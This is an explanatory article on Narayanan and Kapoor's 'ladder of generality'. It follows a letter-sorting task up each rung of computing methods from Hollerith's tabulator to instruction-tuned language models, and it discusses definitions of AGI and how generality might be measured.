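# The ladder of generality: Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of progress toward artificial general intelligence

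## What is the ladder of generality, and what is it meant to show?

The ladder of generality is a picture of the history of computing put forward in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University. Each rung is a method that lets people get a computer to do a new task with less work than the method below it. The bottom rung is machines that do one job, such as tabulating a census, and the top rung, for now, is language models that carry out requests in plain English. Several heads of AI companies expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years. AGI is a hypothetical AI system that would match people across most cognitive or economically valuable tasks, and some researchers fear that people will lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor use the ladder to argue that the history of computing gives little support to either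 the forecast or the fear.

### The book and its fifth chapter

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about forecasting are older than their interest in AGI. Narayanan directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, and Kapoor, a former Facebook engineer, was finishing his doctorate at the university when Princeton Engineering interviewed them about the book. It grew out of Narayanan's 2019 talk "How to recognize AI snake oil", which went viral; TIME reported that people downloaded the slides tens of thousands of times. Narayanan then taught a course on the limits of prediction, which Kapoor took, and the class found what the two call a graveyard of ambitious attempts to predict elections, epidemics and hit videos.

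Narayanan and Kapoor use "snake oil" to mean AI that does not and cannot work as its sellers advertise. They think most of it is predictive AI, which is software sold as able to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime or an applicant will do well in a job. They think much better of generative AI, the kind behind chatbots and image generators. They call its progress "genuine and remarkable" and use chatbots in their own research, though they find the products immature and unreliable. Paul Ohm, who reviewed the book in June 2026 for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, thought it was two books, only one of which fits the title. The case against imminent AGI belongs to the other one, and Narayanan and Kapoor make it while accepting that language models are a real advance.

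They make that case in the fifth chapter, "Is Advanced AI an Existential Threat?", which is about the fear that future AI systems will become too advanced for anyone to control. In the book's introduction, Narayanan and Kapoor object that this fear rests on a "binary notion of AI", in which a system becomes dangerous once it crosses some critical threshold of autonomy or superhuman intelligence. They use the ladder to argue that if computers became general one step at a time, the next system is more likely to be another step than a break with everything before it, and people can learn from how the earlier steps went. They then discuss whether AI could speed up its own development, whether a system could go rogue, and whether governments should ban powerful AI. They close by proposing to defend against specific threats, for instance by tightening security at laboratories that handle dangerous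 viruses.

The ladder alone cannot support that whole case. Slow progress can still lead to a dangerous level of capability, and a history of gradual progress shows at most that people would get some warning. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on other arguments, including that AI acting alone will be no more capable than people using AI.

The rungs, from the bottom up, are special-purpose hardware, programmable computers, stored-program computers, machine learning, deep learning, pretrained models and instruction-tuned models. Narayanan and Kapoor describe each rung as "more general and powerful than the ones below it". They place the technology of 2024 on the seventh rung and leave open what comes above it.

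### What would count as AGI

Whether AGI looks near depends a good deal on the definition, and people don't agree on one. The writer Jasmine Sun has collected more than twenty. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed this problem in "AGI is not a milestone", a May 2025 essay in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. They sort the definitions by whether they concern a system's impact on the world, its internal workings (such as whether it understands causes and can plan and pick up new skills as people do), or its behavior in controlled settings. They argue that every type of definition is either too strict or too weak.

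OpenAI's 2018 definition describes AGI by its impact, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor like the focus on consequences but object that the definition describes the state of the world, and that no laboratory could test a system for it. In their example, whether an AI system can outperform a medical researcher on its own depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They think society should not and will not allow this, in which case the system cannot do the researcher's job, however capable it is. The meaning of "most economically valuable work" also changes, because tasks lose value as machines take them over and people shift to other tasks.

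Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". He begins with abilities, such as proving unsolved mathematical theorems and writing difficult software from scratch, and then adds what the system is allowed to do in the world, including acting on the internet, ordering materials and directing experiments. In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor separate these two parts. The abilities belong to the system, and a tester can examine them. Narayanan and Kapoor call the rest power, and the people who deploy a system decide how much of it the system has.

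"AI as Normal Technology", their April 2025 essay, gives a definition that fits the ladder more closely. It describes AGI, as people often conceive of it, as a system that can do everything "out of the box", so that nobody needs to develop applications. On the ladder, this is the limit of the climb, where getting a computer to do one more task takes no work.

The same machine could count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. A model that proves the theorems and writes the software would meet much of the first half of Amodei's description. It might still be far from meeting OpenAI's, because firms would have to reorganize and laws might have to change before it did most of the valuable work. It would also fail the out-of-the-box test as long as anyone had to build an application around it. So a person who says AGI is two years away and one who says it is decades away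 may agree about everything the model can do. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that a system could plausibly satisfy some definitions of AGI and still fail badly at many real-world tasks. They also argue that people may not know they have built AGI even after the fact.

The differing definitions of AGI create a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor as well as for their opponents. Anyone who claims that AGI is far up the ladder has to say where it is, and its position depends on the definition. Under OpenAI's definition, the ladder may not reach AGI at all, because that definition depends on how economies use the methods after researchers have found them.

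### Three claims in the chapter

The journalist Timothy B. Lee quotes the fifth chapter at length in *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, published in Understanding AI the month after the book came out. He calls its argument his favorite case for skepticism about existential risk from AI. The passages he quotes on the ladder contain three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that generality comes in degrees, rather than dividing AI into "general" and "not general". They write that "the history of AI reveals a gradual increase in generality". Anyone can check this historical claim by asking what each new method let people do that they could not do before. If it is right, AGI is a line that somebody draws across the ladder, and the history does not settle where the line should go. In the introduction, they also see "every reason to think that this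 pattern of step-by-step progress will continue". This forecast is about the manner of progress and gives no date.

When Lee wrote, in the autumn of 2024, companies were trying to build models that could make long-term plans and reason about complex problems. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know whether any of the thousands of current innovations will turn out to be the next step, and they add, "Nor do we know how many more steps on the ladder there are." These are separate questions, since someone could be sure which innovation was the next rung and still have no idea how many come after it. Other people can also appeal to this uncertainty. A reader who commented under Lee's article in Understanding AI pointed out that nobody can rule out that highly capable AI is about one more breakthrough away.

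Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that AGI is some way off, writing that "we're not very high up on the ladder yet". This is hard to reconcile with their admission that they don't know how many steps there are. The steps already climbed don't show how many remain, so the claim needs support from something other than the history. In the same chapter, they argue that most human knowledge is tacit (people gain it by practice and do not write it down), so beyond some point AI systems will have to learn from long periods of dealing with people. That may be correct, but it is a claim about what machines can learn and how fast, and one could accept or reject it without looking at the ladder.

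Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny that AGI could come. Lee quotes them as calling it a "serious long-term possibility", but it is unclear how long a term they have in mind. In *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum took later comments by Narayanan to imply a gradual path to AGI, or something very much like it, over the next few decades, but worried about having misunderstood him. Narayanan and Kapoor have been reluctant to give dates. When the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which events move far faster, asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they replied that it would look pretty much like the world of 2025. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045 when pressed, as they recount in a September 2025 guide to their views in their newsletter, by then renamed AI as Normal Technology.

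### The ladder in "AI as Normal Technology"

The newsletter took its new name from the essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published on April 15, 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the essay as the start of a second project and plan to finish a book on it in late 2026. In *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online*, which they updated in September 2025, they explain that *AI Snake Oil* covered AI's present and near-term effects, while the new work is a framework for thinking about its future effects. The framework's main idea is that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, whose economic effects took decades to arrive.

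To explain the delay, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the use of those methods to make products and applications. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads. The ladder belongs to the invention stage. "We conceptualize progress in AI methods as a ladder of generality," they write in the AI Snake Oil newsletter's version of the essay. They describe the steps much as before, in terms of the effort a programmer has to spend on a new task.

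In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use the ladder differently than in the book, where it was a reply to people who expect a threshold. Here they are wary of a tempting inference from the ladder, that if every rung reduces the work of building an application, enough rungs will reduce it to zero, at which point we would have AGI. They grant that the work has shrunk in some fields. Large language models have made it fairly trivial to develop a translation program, and AlphaZero, a game-playing system, can teach itself chess in a few hours from little more than the rules. But they deny that this has happened in work where mistakes have serious consequences and simulation is hard. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because safety limited how much driving each round of improvement could involve. On this account, useful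 products may arrive slowly even if researchers climb the ladder quickly.

The ladder represents the methods that researchers invent, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat the spread of AI through society separately. Some readers have confused the two. In his Jotwell review, Ohm writes that innovation and diffusion require slow and messy changes across society, and that Narayanan and Kapoor describe those changes through the metaphor of climbing the ladder. This mistake would affect how someone interprets evidence. On Ohm's reading, if law firms were slow to buy AI tools, that would be a sign that the climb was slow. In the essay's terms, it would be evidence of slow adoption and would have no bearing on how many rungs researchers have built.

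Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more weight on the later stages. In the guide in AI as Normal Technology, they write that their framework predicts slow timelines "not because capabilities will hit a wall but because impacts will be slow". They add that a disappointing model should not win anyone over to their view, and a breakthrough tomorrow should not put anyone off it. That may be true of their thesis about impacts, but the 2024 chapter's remark about being low on the ladder concerns methods, and several new rungs in quick succession would cast doubt on it.

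## What did each rung change?

In the caption to their drawing of the ladder in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that higher rungs take less programmer effort "for some tasks", so they don't claim this for every task. They cite five works for the drawing: Herman Hollerith's 1894 paper on his tabulating machine, a 1944 news report of a new calculator at Harvard, a report on the launch of IBM's System/360 in 1964, a 1999 paper on filtering spam, and the 2012 paper on AlexNet, a neural network for recognizing images. These correspond to the lowest five rungs, and pretrained and instruction-tuned models came later.

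Following one job up the ladder shows what each rung changed. Suppose a company receives several thousand letters a week and wants to separate the complaints from the orders, thank-you notes and questions about opening hours. A clerk can do this after a morning's practice, but would struggle to write down exactly what makes a letter a complaint. Most of the ladder's later history is about getting around that difficulty.

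### From wiring to stored programs

The United States used Hollerith's machines to tabulate its 1890 census, which covered about 63 million people. Clerks punched a card for each person, and the position of each hole recorded a fact such as sex or birthplace. An operator laid the card in a press and brought down a plate of spring-loaded pins. Where the card had a hole, a pin passed through into a cup of mercury and closed a circuit, which advanced a counter by one. This replaced tallying by hand. The wiring suited only the 1890 census. Hollerith's tabulators had no plugboard until 1906, when he added one that made them easier to rewire for other jobs.

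A machine of this kind would do very little for the company with the letters. Somebody would have to design and build it, and a clerk would still have to read every letter, decide whether it was a complaint or something else, and punch the matching hole in a card. The machine would only count the cards and perhaps open the lid of the right compartment in a sorting box.

With programmable computers, people no longer had to build a new machine for each job. The Harvard calculator of 1944 read its instructions from punched paper tape, so people could switch it to a different calculation by punching a new tape. ENIAC, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania finished in 1945 for the US Army, was far faster. It had about 18,000 vacuum tubes and could do about 5,000 additions a second. But to program it, operators had to run cables between its units and set switches by hand. They could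 spend weeks planning the setup on paper and then days plugging it in.

On such a machine, the company could sort letters without commissioning any hardware. Clerks would convert each word into a numeric code. A programmer would plan a procedure that counts how often the codes for "refund", "broken" and "unacceptable" occur and compares the total with a threshold. To process invoices the next day, the operators would have to pull out the cables and rewire the machine.

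The next change was to put the program in the machine's memory. On June 21, 1948, Frederic Williams, Tom Kilburn and Geoff Tootill ran the first program on the Manchester Baby, a small experimental computer that held its instructions in the same electronic memory as its numbers. The program had 17 instructions and took 52 minutes to find the largest proper factor of 2^18 by trying smaller numbers one after another. To switch the machine to another program, somebody only had to load different contents into its memory.

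Because a stored program is data, other programs can read and change it, which makes compilers possible. Lee recounts in Understanding AI that programmers first wrote in binary code, which was tedious and error-prone. Compilers then let them write in languages such as Fortran and COBOL, and translated the result into machine code. By the ladder's definition, compilers seem to be a separate rung, since they reduce the effort of programming almost anything. In the book, Narayanan and Kapoor instead cite this kind of automation as a precedent for AI that helps build AI.

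With a stored-program computer and a compiler, the company's programmer can write rules in something close to readable English. One rule might put any letter containing "refund" in the complaints pile. Then a customer writes to thank the company for a refund, and the rule needs an exception. Another writes "I have no complaints", which a rule that looks for "complaints" would misfile. A third says only that she has been waiting for an answer since March, which uses none of the listed words. The programmer can fix each case in minutes without rewiring the machine, but has to think of the case first.

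In one sense, the stored-program computer was already as general as a computer can be. In *From So Simple a Beginning*, Shadbolt (2022) recalls Alan Turing's earlier proof that a single machine can compute any computable sequence. Apart from limits on memory and time, then, a stored-program computer can run every method on the upper rungs, including a large language model. The upper rungs reduced how much people have to understand and spell out before the computer can do a job. Some jobs never required much of either. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives the example of billing, which can be programmed from a few simple business rules. For face recognition, by contrast, people don't know how to write the software by hand at all. Sorting complaints is somewhere between the two.

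The dates of the rungs are less exact than a drawing suggests. A rung's date can mark either the first demonstration of a method or the time when it became useful to many people, and for machine learning the two are about four decades apart. Narayanan and Kapoor's source for a stored-program machine appears to be the report on the System/360, which IBM sold as one computer for business, science and government. That report came 16 years after the Baby.

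### Learning from examples

Machine learning replaced written rules with labelled examples. Narayanan and Kapoor write, in a passage of their book that Understanding AI quotes, that it "eliminated the need to write new software", so that people need only "assemble a dataset and devise a learning algorithm suited to that data".

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from 1958, is an early example and simple enough to describe completely. Shadbolt explains that Rosenblatt meant it as a model of a neuron. It takes several inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and sends a signal if the sum exceeds a threshold. If the inputs are x₁ to xₙ, the weights w₁ to wₙ and the threshold θ, the output y is 1 when

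w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

and 0 otherwise. For the letters, each input could stand for one word in the vocabulary, with the value 1 if the word appears in the letter and 0 if it doesn't. An output of 1 means "complaint".

The weights start as random numbers. During training, the perceptron classifies a letter that a clerk has already labelled, and if it gets the answer wrong, each weight changes by η(t − y)xᵢ, where t is the correct label and η is a small step size. When the perceptron misses a complaint that contains the word "refund", the weight for "refund" goes up a little, as do the weights for all the other words in that letter. Over many letters, the words that distinguish complaints end up with high weights, without anyone having to specify which words those are.

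Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a perceptron cannot learn some patterns, however many examples it gets. Suppose that, among the letters, those with only one of the words "disappointed" and "not" are complaints ("this is not what I ordered"), those with both are compliments ("I was not disappointed"), and those with neither are routine. To flag both kinds of complaint, the perceptron needs w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. To let the routine letters through, it needs θ ≥ 0. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the perceptron flags the compliments too, and no set of weights gets all four cases right.

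Research on neural networks then went out of fashion for a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor give this as a notable example of the AI field crowding around popular ideas and exploring too few unpopular ones. Meanwhile, people used other kinds of machine learning for practical work. In the 1999 paper that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, Harris Drucker, Donghui Wu and Vladimir Vapnik trained support vector machines to separate spam from other email, a task very close to sorting letters. A support vector machine looks for the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between two groups of examples. Drucker, Wu and Vapnik described each message by the words in it, using the 1,000 most informative features in one dataset and more than 7,000 in another. The method worked best when each feature recorded only whether a word was present, and it took much less time to train than boosted decision trees,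 the other method that performed acceptably.

At this rung, the company asks its clerks to label a few thousand old letters as "complaint" or "other". It also needs an engineer to decide how to describe a letter to the learning algorithm, such as whether to treat "not happy" as a single item and whether to take into account the letter's length or that half of it is in capitals. These choices can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. If the company later wants to pick out urgent letters, the engineer can reuse much of the code, but the clerks have to label all the letters again.

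"Eliminated the need to write new software" is therefore too strong. Machine learning removes the need to write the logic of the decision, but the company still needs ordinary software to take in the letters and send them to the right desks. Narayanan and Kapoor say much the same in the later essay about social media companies, which recommend posts with increasingly general machine learning models but still write the business logic, user interface and other components by hand. Together, those components can total around a million lines of code.

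### Deep learning and the end of hand-made features

Adding layers to a neural network solves the problem of the disappointed customers. One unit in a middle layer can learn to respond only when "not" and "disappointed" appear together, and the output unit can then subtract its signal. Middle layers are hard to train because the clerks' labels give the right output for the whole network but not for the units inside it. Shadbolt dates the solution to the mid-1980s, when researchers took up an algorithm called backpropagation. It measures the error at the output and works backward through the layers, using the chain rule from calculus to find how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The algorithm then moves each weight w a small step in the direction that reduces the error E, from w to w − η ∂E/∂w.

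Researchers had the central idea of deep learning more than 25 years before its breakthrough. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the delay partly to a lack of adequate hardware, especially graphics processing units (chips designed to draw images, which can do many simple calculations at once). Shadbolt puts more weight on data, which were scarce and expensive until the web supplied billions of pages and images. A rung may thus depend on more than a new method, and a lack of hardware or data can delay it long after somebody has had the idea.

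The breakthrough came in 2012, in an annual competition to recognize the contents of photographs. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million images from the ImageNet collection, each sorted by hand into one of 1,000 categories. A system could make five guesses for each test image, and the organizers counted an error if none was right. AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

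The difference in method matters at least as much as the difference in scores. The runner-up combined several classifiers that used hand-designed descriptions of the patterns in small patches of an image. AlexNet started from the colors of the pixels and learned from the labels alone which patterns to look for, so people no longer had to supply the features. It had about 60 million adjustable parameters in eight layers, and the Toronto group trained it for five or six days on two graphics cards of the kind sold for video games.

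The winning figure came from averaging seven networks, two of which the Toronto group had first trained on a larger set of about 15 million ImageNet images and then adjusted for the competition. The result therefore already relied a little on pretraining, which belongs to the next rung. A single network without this extra training still had an error rate of 18.2% on the group's validation images, far below 26.2%.

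Google Translate gives a rough measure of how much code deep learning could replace. According to O'Reilly, Jeff Dean of Google reported that 500 lines of code written with TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, had replaced 500,000 lines in Google Translate. The article calls lines of code a questionable metric, and the short program also relies on the much larger TensorFlow library. Still, the older version of Google Translate already used statistical learning, so the comparison suggests how much less hand-written code deep learning needed than an earlier kind of machine learning.

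Deep learning was less useful for the company's letters. The engineer no longer has to decide whether "not happy" counts as one item, because the network can take in the raw text. But the network needs many labels, because it has to learn a great deal about language from them. In 2015, Xiang Zhang, Junbo Zhao and Yann LeCun compared networks that read text character by character with older methods that count words and short phrases. They found that the older methods remained strong on datasets of up to several hundred thousand examples, and that the networks began to do better only when there were several million. A company with 5,000 labelled letters would have done well to stay on the rung below. Narayanan and Kapoor's caption needs the qualifier "for some tasks" because of cases like this.

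### Pretrained models

Pretraining addresses the shortage of labels by training a model to predict hidden words in a huge body of writing. The original text contains the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. To predict words well, the model has to learn a good deal about grammar, about which words mean similar things, and about the world. People can then adapt the same model to many tasks.

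BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned by filling in blanks. The training program selected 15% of the word pieces in a passage, hid most of them, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. Google's researchers trained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, and its larger version had 340 million parameters. To use it for a task, an engineer adds one small layer on top and briefly trains the whole network on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. The researchers reported that each of their results took at most an hour to reproduce on one of Google's specialized processors, starting from the pretrained model.

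This reduces the number of letters the clerks have to label. In a 2018 study of text classification, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder found that a pretrained language model with 100 labelled examples could do as well as a model trained from scratch on up to 100 times as many. One of their tasks was to tell favorable film reviews from unfavorable ones, which is similar to recognizing an angry customer. The 100-fold result depends on also training the model on unlabelled texts from the task, but the company has plenty of old letters to use. So the company now needs a few hundred labels and an engineer who knows how to fine-tune a model.

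OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, made even fine-tuning optional. It predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it, and training adjusts its 175 billion parameters to minimize the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where p is the probability that the model gives to the piece that comes next. OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of raw web text down to about 570 gigabytes, then added books and Wikipedia. Shadbolt gives the unfiltered 45 terabytes as the size of the training data. He also says that the model cost millions of dollars to produce. Users of such a model don't have to repeat this work, but somebody has to pay for it once, and most companies could not afford to.

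GPT-3 surprised many people because it could often take on a task from a handful of examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. OpenAI's researchers called this few-shot learning. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% with a few dozen. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it reached 86.4% with examples, about 18 percentage points above the previous best. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language understanding tasks, it scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, slightly better than a fine-tuned BERT at 69.0 but far below the best fine-tuned system at 89.0. On one SuperGLUE task, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it got 49.4%, no better than chance.

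These results support the claim that GPT-3 was more general in the ladder's sense, since people could get fair performance on many tasks with very little work. Collecting labels and fine-tuning often still gave better performance on a single task. Narayanan and Kapoor say that learning from examples in the prompt already needs very little data but works only for a limited set of tasks.

To sort letters with GPT-3, somebody at the company types out a dozen of them, writes "complaint" or "other" after each, adds a new letter, and lets the model continue the text. If the examples are clear, it will usually continue with one of the two words. This requires no further training, but the person does need some skill in arranging the examples, because the model continues documents and has no particular tendency to follow instructions.

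### Instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning addresses that last difficulty. A model that has only been pretrained may answer the question "Is this letter a complaint?", or it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. With InstructGPT, from early 2022, OpenAI tried to turn GPT-3 into a model that does what the user asks.

The training had three stages and relied on about 40 contractors. First, the contractors wrote good responses to a range of requests, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts paired with such responses. Next, they ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score r. For each pair in which the contractors preferred response A to response B, training minimizes −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ maps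 any number to a value between 0 and 1. This loss is small when A scores well above B. In the third stage, the language model wrote responses to new prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model. Without the penalty, the model could learn to produce odd responses that score well but that nobody would want.

Contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. They preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Some of that advantage came from GPT-3's difficulty inferring what people wanted, and careful prompting could narrow the gap. When GPT-3's prompt included examples, contractors preferred InstructGPT about 71% of the time.

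The contractors judged how well a response served the request, and most requests came from customers of OpenAI's own service, so their judgments don't show that the small model knew more than the large one. Google's 2021 FLAN project gives better evidence that instruction tuning helps with new tasks. Its researchers rewrote more than 60 existing datasets as instructions and fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on them, holding back every dataset of the type they meant to test. The tuned model beat GPT-3, prompted without examples, on 20 of 25 datasets.

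At this point, the manager can paste in a letter and ask whether it is a complaint, without an engineer's help. Pretraining had already removed most of the need to gather training data, but instruction tuning made plain requests reliable enough for ordinary users. Understanding AI combines these two rungs when it describes pretrained models such as GPT-4 as the step at which users no longer gather training data and can state a task in plain English.

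The manager still has to decide what counts as a complaint, for example, whether a polite mention of a late delivery is one. With written rules or labelled examples, the company had to settle such cases before the system could work. Now it can leave them unsettled, and nobody may notice for months how the model is classifying them. The clerks' labels are still useful, but for testing the system rather than building it. If the company wants to know how often the model is right, somebody has to read a few hundred letters and compare their own labels with the model's.

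Developers have kept adding to models after their initial training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that improvements increasingly come from such techniques, including ones that let a model use more computing power before it answers.

### Expert systems and the methods that did not last

In 1985, a company that wanted AI to sort its mail would probably have bought an expert system, a method that has no rung on the ladder. Shadbolt describes expert systems as a commercial success of the 1980s and early 1990s, with uses from medicine to aerospace and logistics. To build one, an engineer interviewed specialists and wrote down what they knew as if-then rules. A separate program, the inference engine, applied the rules, working either forward from known facts to conclusions or backward from a question to the facts needed to answer it. Many systems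 also attached a degree of certainty to each rule.

For the letters, the engineer would interview the most experienced clerk and write down rules such as "if the letter mentions a refund and does not thank anyone, it is a complaint, with certainty 0.7". Decisions made by such rules are easier to explain than those of learned systems. Shadbolt gives the example of a medical system with a rule that a white blood cell count below 2,500 is low. A doctor who wants to know why the system reached its diagnosis can read the rule and dispute it. If a neural network files a customer's complaint under "other", the customer cannot get that kind of explanation, and Shadbolt says explaining such networks remains a significant challenge.

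Expert systems made computers more general to some extent. MYCIN, a system from Stanford University in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. Its developers later removed the medical rules and kept the inference engine, which they named EMYCIN, for "empty MYCIN". Other teams added rules for other problems, such as lung disease, without having to write an engine themselves. *AI as Normal Technology* defines generality by how much effort a new task takes, so that saving should count as some gain in generality.

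There are two likely reasons it has not counted for enough. The engine carried over from one task to the next, but the rules, which were most of the work, did not. The rules were also hard to write and maintain, because people had to extract them from experts who often could not say how they reached their decisions, and then keep them consistent as their number grew. The method therefore stayed close to ordinary programming in what it required people to supply. Shadbolt attributes the decline partly to the difficulty of maintaining large systems and to inflated expectations.

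The other reason is that a ladder cannot show branches. Narayanan and Kapoor say that each step rests on the ones below it. Machine learning needs stored-program computers, and instruction tuning needs a pretrained model. But machine learning does not need expert systems, and the perceptron is older than any of the commercial ones. Expert systems are better understood as a branch that developed from the stored-program computer alongside machine learning and then largely stopped developing. Some of the work still survived elsewhere. Shadbolt credits the structured descriptions of objects in these systems with helping to spread object-oriented programming, which is now used throughout software.

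Other famous systems are missing from the ladder because they were powerful without being general. IBM's Deep Blue, which defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could evaluate 100 to 200 million positions a second. It relied on chips IBM had designed for chess, so part of it belongs on the lowest rung, next to Hollerith's tabulator. IBM's Watson, which combined many techniques to win the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, looked much more general because the questions could be about almost anything. IBM then tried to make it do a physician's work. According to Shadbolt, moving the system's abilities to a new field proved very difficult, and the result was a set of assistants for routine tasks.

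The ladder is therefore tidier than the history. It records the methods that turned out to support later ones, which could be identified only in hindsight. Someone drawing it in 1985 would very likely have put expert systems at the top and might well have left out neural networks, which had been unfashionable since Minsky and Papert's critique. The ladder also omits the time and money spent on methods that produced little, so the number of rungs is a poor guide to how many attempts it took to find each one.

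## What does the ladder measure, and what does it leave out?

The ladder ranks methods by generality, which Narayanan and Kapoor define in terms of human effort. A higher rung reduces the effort a new task takes and increases the number of tasks people can get done with a given amount of effort. They give this definition in words, but it is easy to write as a formula, which makes it clearer which comparisons the ladder supports.

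### Counting the tasks that people can afford

Let E(r, t) be the hours of human work needed to get a computer to do task t with the best method available at rung r or below, and let B be a budget in hours. The generality of rung r at that budget is

G(r, B) = the number of tasks t for which E(r, t) ≤ B

Because of the words "or below", E never rises from one rung to the next, and G never falls. Engineers still have their old methods when a new one arrives, as the company with 5,000 labelled letters could keep counting words after deep learning came along. In this sense, it is true by definition that computers became more general with each new method. The historical claim has content only if it includes how far E fell and for which tasks.

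The table below uses invented hours for the company's letters and three other jobs.

| Task | Stored program | Machine learning | Pretrained model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up invoices | 40 | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| Separate complaints from other letters | 400 | 80 | 15 | 1 |
| Spot damaged goods in customers' photographs | 5,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 2 |
| Drive a van across town | 10 million | 9 million | 8 million | 8 million |

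With 100 hours, the company can get one of the four jobs done using stored programs, two using machine learning, and three using either a pretrained or an instruction-tuned model. A manager with five hours can't get any done on the first three rungs, but can get three done with an instruction-tuned model. Progress is steady and then levels off for the company, while the manager sees a sudden jump, so whether the history is "gradual," as Narayanan and Kapoor describe it, depends on how much time the user has.

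Driving stays out of reach of both budgets, which is consistent with the qualifier "for some tasks" in Narayanan and Kapoor's caption.

The formula also needs a list of tasks, which the definition does not supply. Sorting letters in French could be a separate task from sorting them in English, or the same one. Instruction tuning would look like a huge step if the list included more office jobs, and a small one if it included more jobs like driving. One could give each task a weight, such as its economic value, and add up the weights instead of counting tasks. G would still never fall, but the size of each step would depend on the weights.

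### Who does the work, and how well

A stored-program computer can in principle run any program, so with an unlimited budget G would be the same on that rung and every rung above it. Given enough time, programmers could have typed in the weights of a language model by hand. These rungs differ in G only when the budget is finite, because higher rungs reduce the budget a task requires.

They also moved much of the work to other people. The definition counts the effort of programmers and users but leaves out the developers who build a shared model. If developers spend F hours on a model and people use it for n tasks, the total human effort per task is E + F/n. Suppose a pretrained model takes 650,000 hours to build (another invented number). In the table, it saves the company 65 hours on its letters, so people would have to use it for 10,000 similar tasks before total human work went down. A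 popular model easily passes that point, but a model for a rare language or an obscure branch of engineering might never reach it. The definition also leaves out computing costs. A method that saved an hour of work by using a thousand dollars' worth of electricity would still count as a rung.

Users may also have to repeat the same effort. In "AGI is not a milestone", Narayanan and Kapoor describe a user who wants code for a software library released after a model was trained. With enough documentation and instructions, the model may eventually get it right. But this does not change the model's weights, so the next user has to give it the same help. A programmer would need that help only once. Software can save notes from one session for the next, which reduces the repeated effort without improving the model itself.

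E also depends on how good the result has to be. An hour's work may get the manager a sorter that is right nine times out of ten. But if the company has promised to answer every complaint within two weeks, someone has to label test letters, find which complaints the model misses, and add checks, which could take a month. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability-reliability gap, and ask the reader to imagine a food delivery app that works only 80% of the time. They say methods for improving reliability often differ between applications. If they are right, reliability is the part of E that a general method reduces least, though they noted in late 2024 that reasoning models seemed to be getting more reliable too. The measure would be better as E(r, t, q), where q is the required standard. Demonstrations tend to use a low q, so they make a rung look higher than it is for a firm that needs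 a high q.

AGI in the out-of-the-box sense would be a rung where E is close to zero for every task, at whatever standard the task requires. A large G doesn't establish this, because a new method could bring E under an hour for 99% of tasks and leave it at several million hours for driving.

E also cannot fall to zero, because somebody has to say what they want. However good the machine is, the manager has to decide what counts as a complaint and explain that decision, as they would to a new clerk. A fairer threshold might be the effort it takes to brief a competent person. AGI would then be a rung on which no task takes more effort than that. A system that needed no setup would have to do better than any human employee, and it seems odd to require that of a machine that only has to match people.

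### Other ways to measure generality

Most rival definitions don't mention the people who use the machine. They come from a tradition that wanted to build general minds and only later asked how to recognize one. Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)* describes the learning systems that followed the breakthroughs of the 1980s as "narrow" because each could do only the task it was trained for, such as playing backgammon. Sun writes that generality returned as a serious goal in the early 2000s, and that Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg coined and popularized the term AGI in 2002, when Goertzel was looking for a book title.

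Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, published a mathematical definition with Marcus Hutter in 2007. In words, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, the score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

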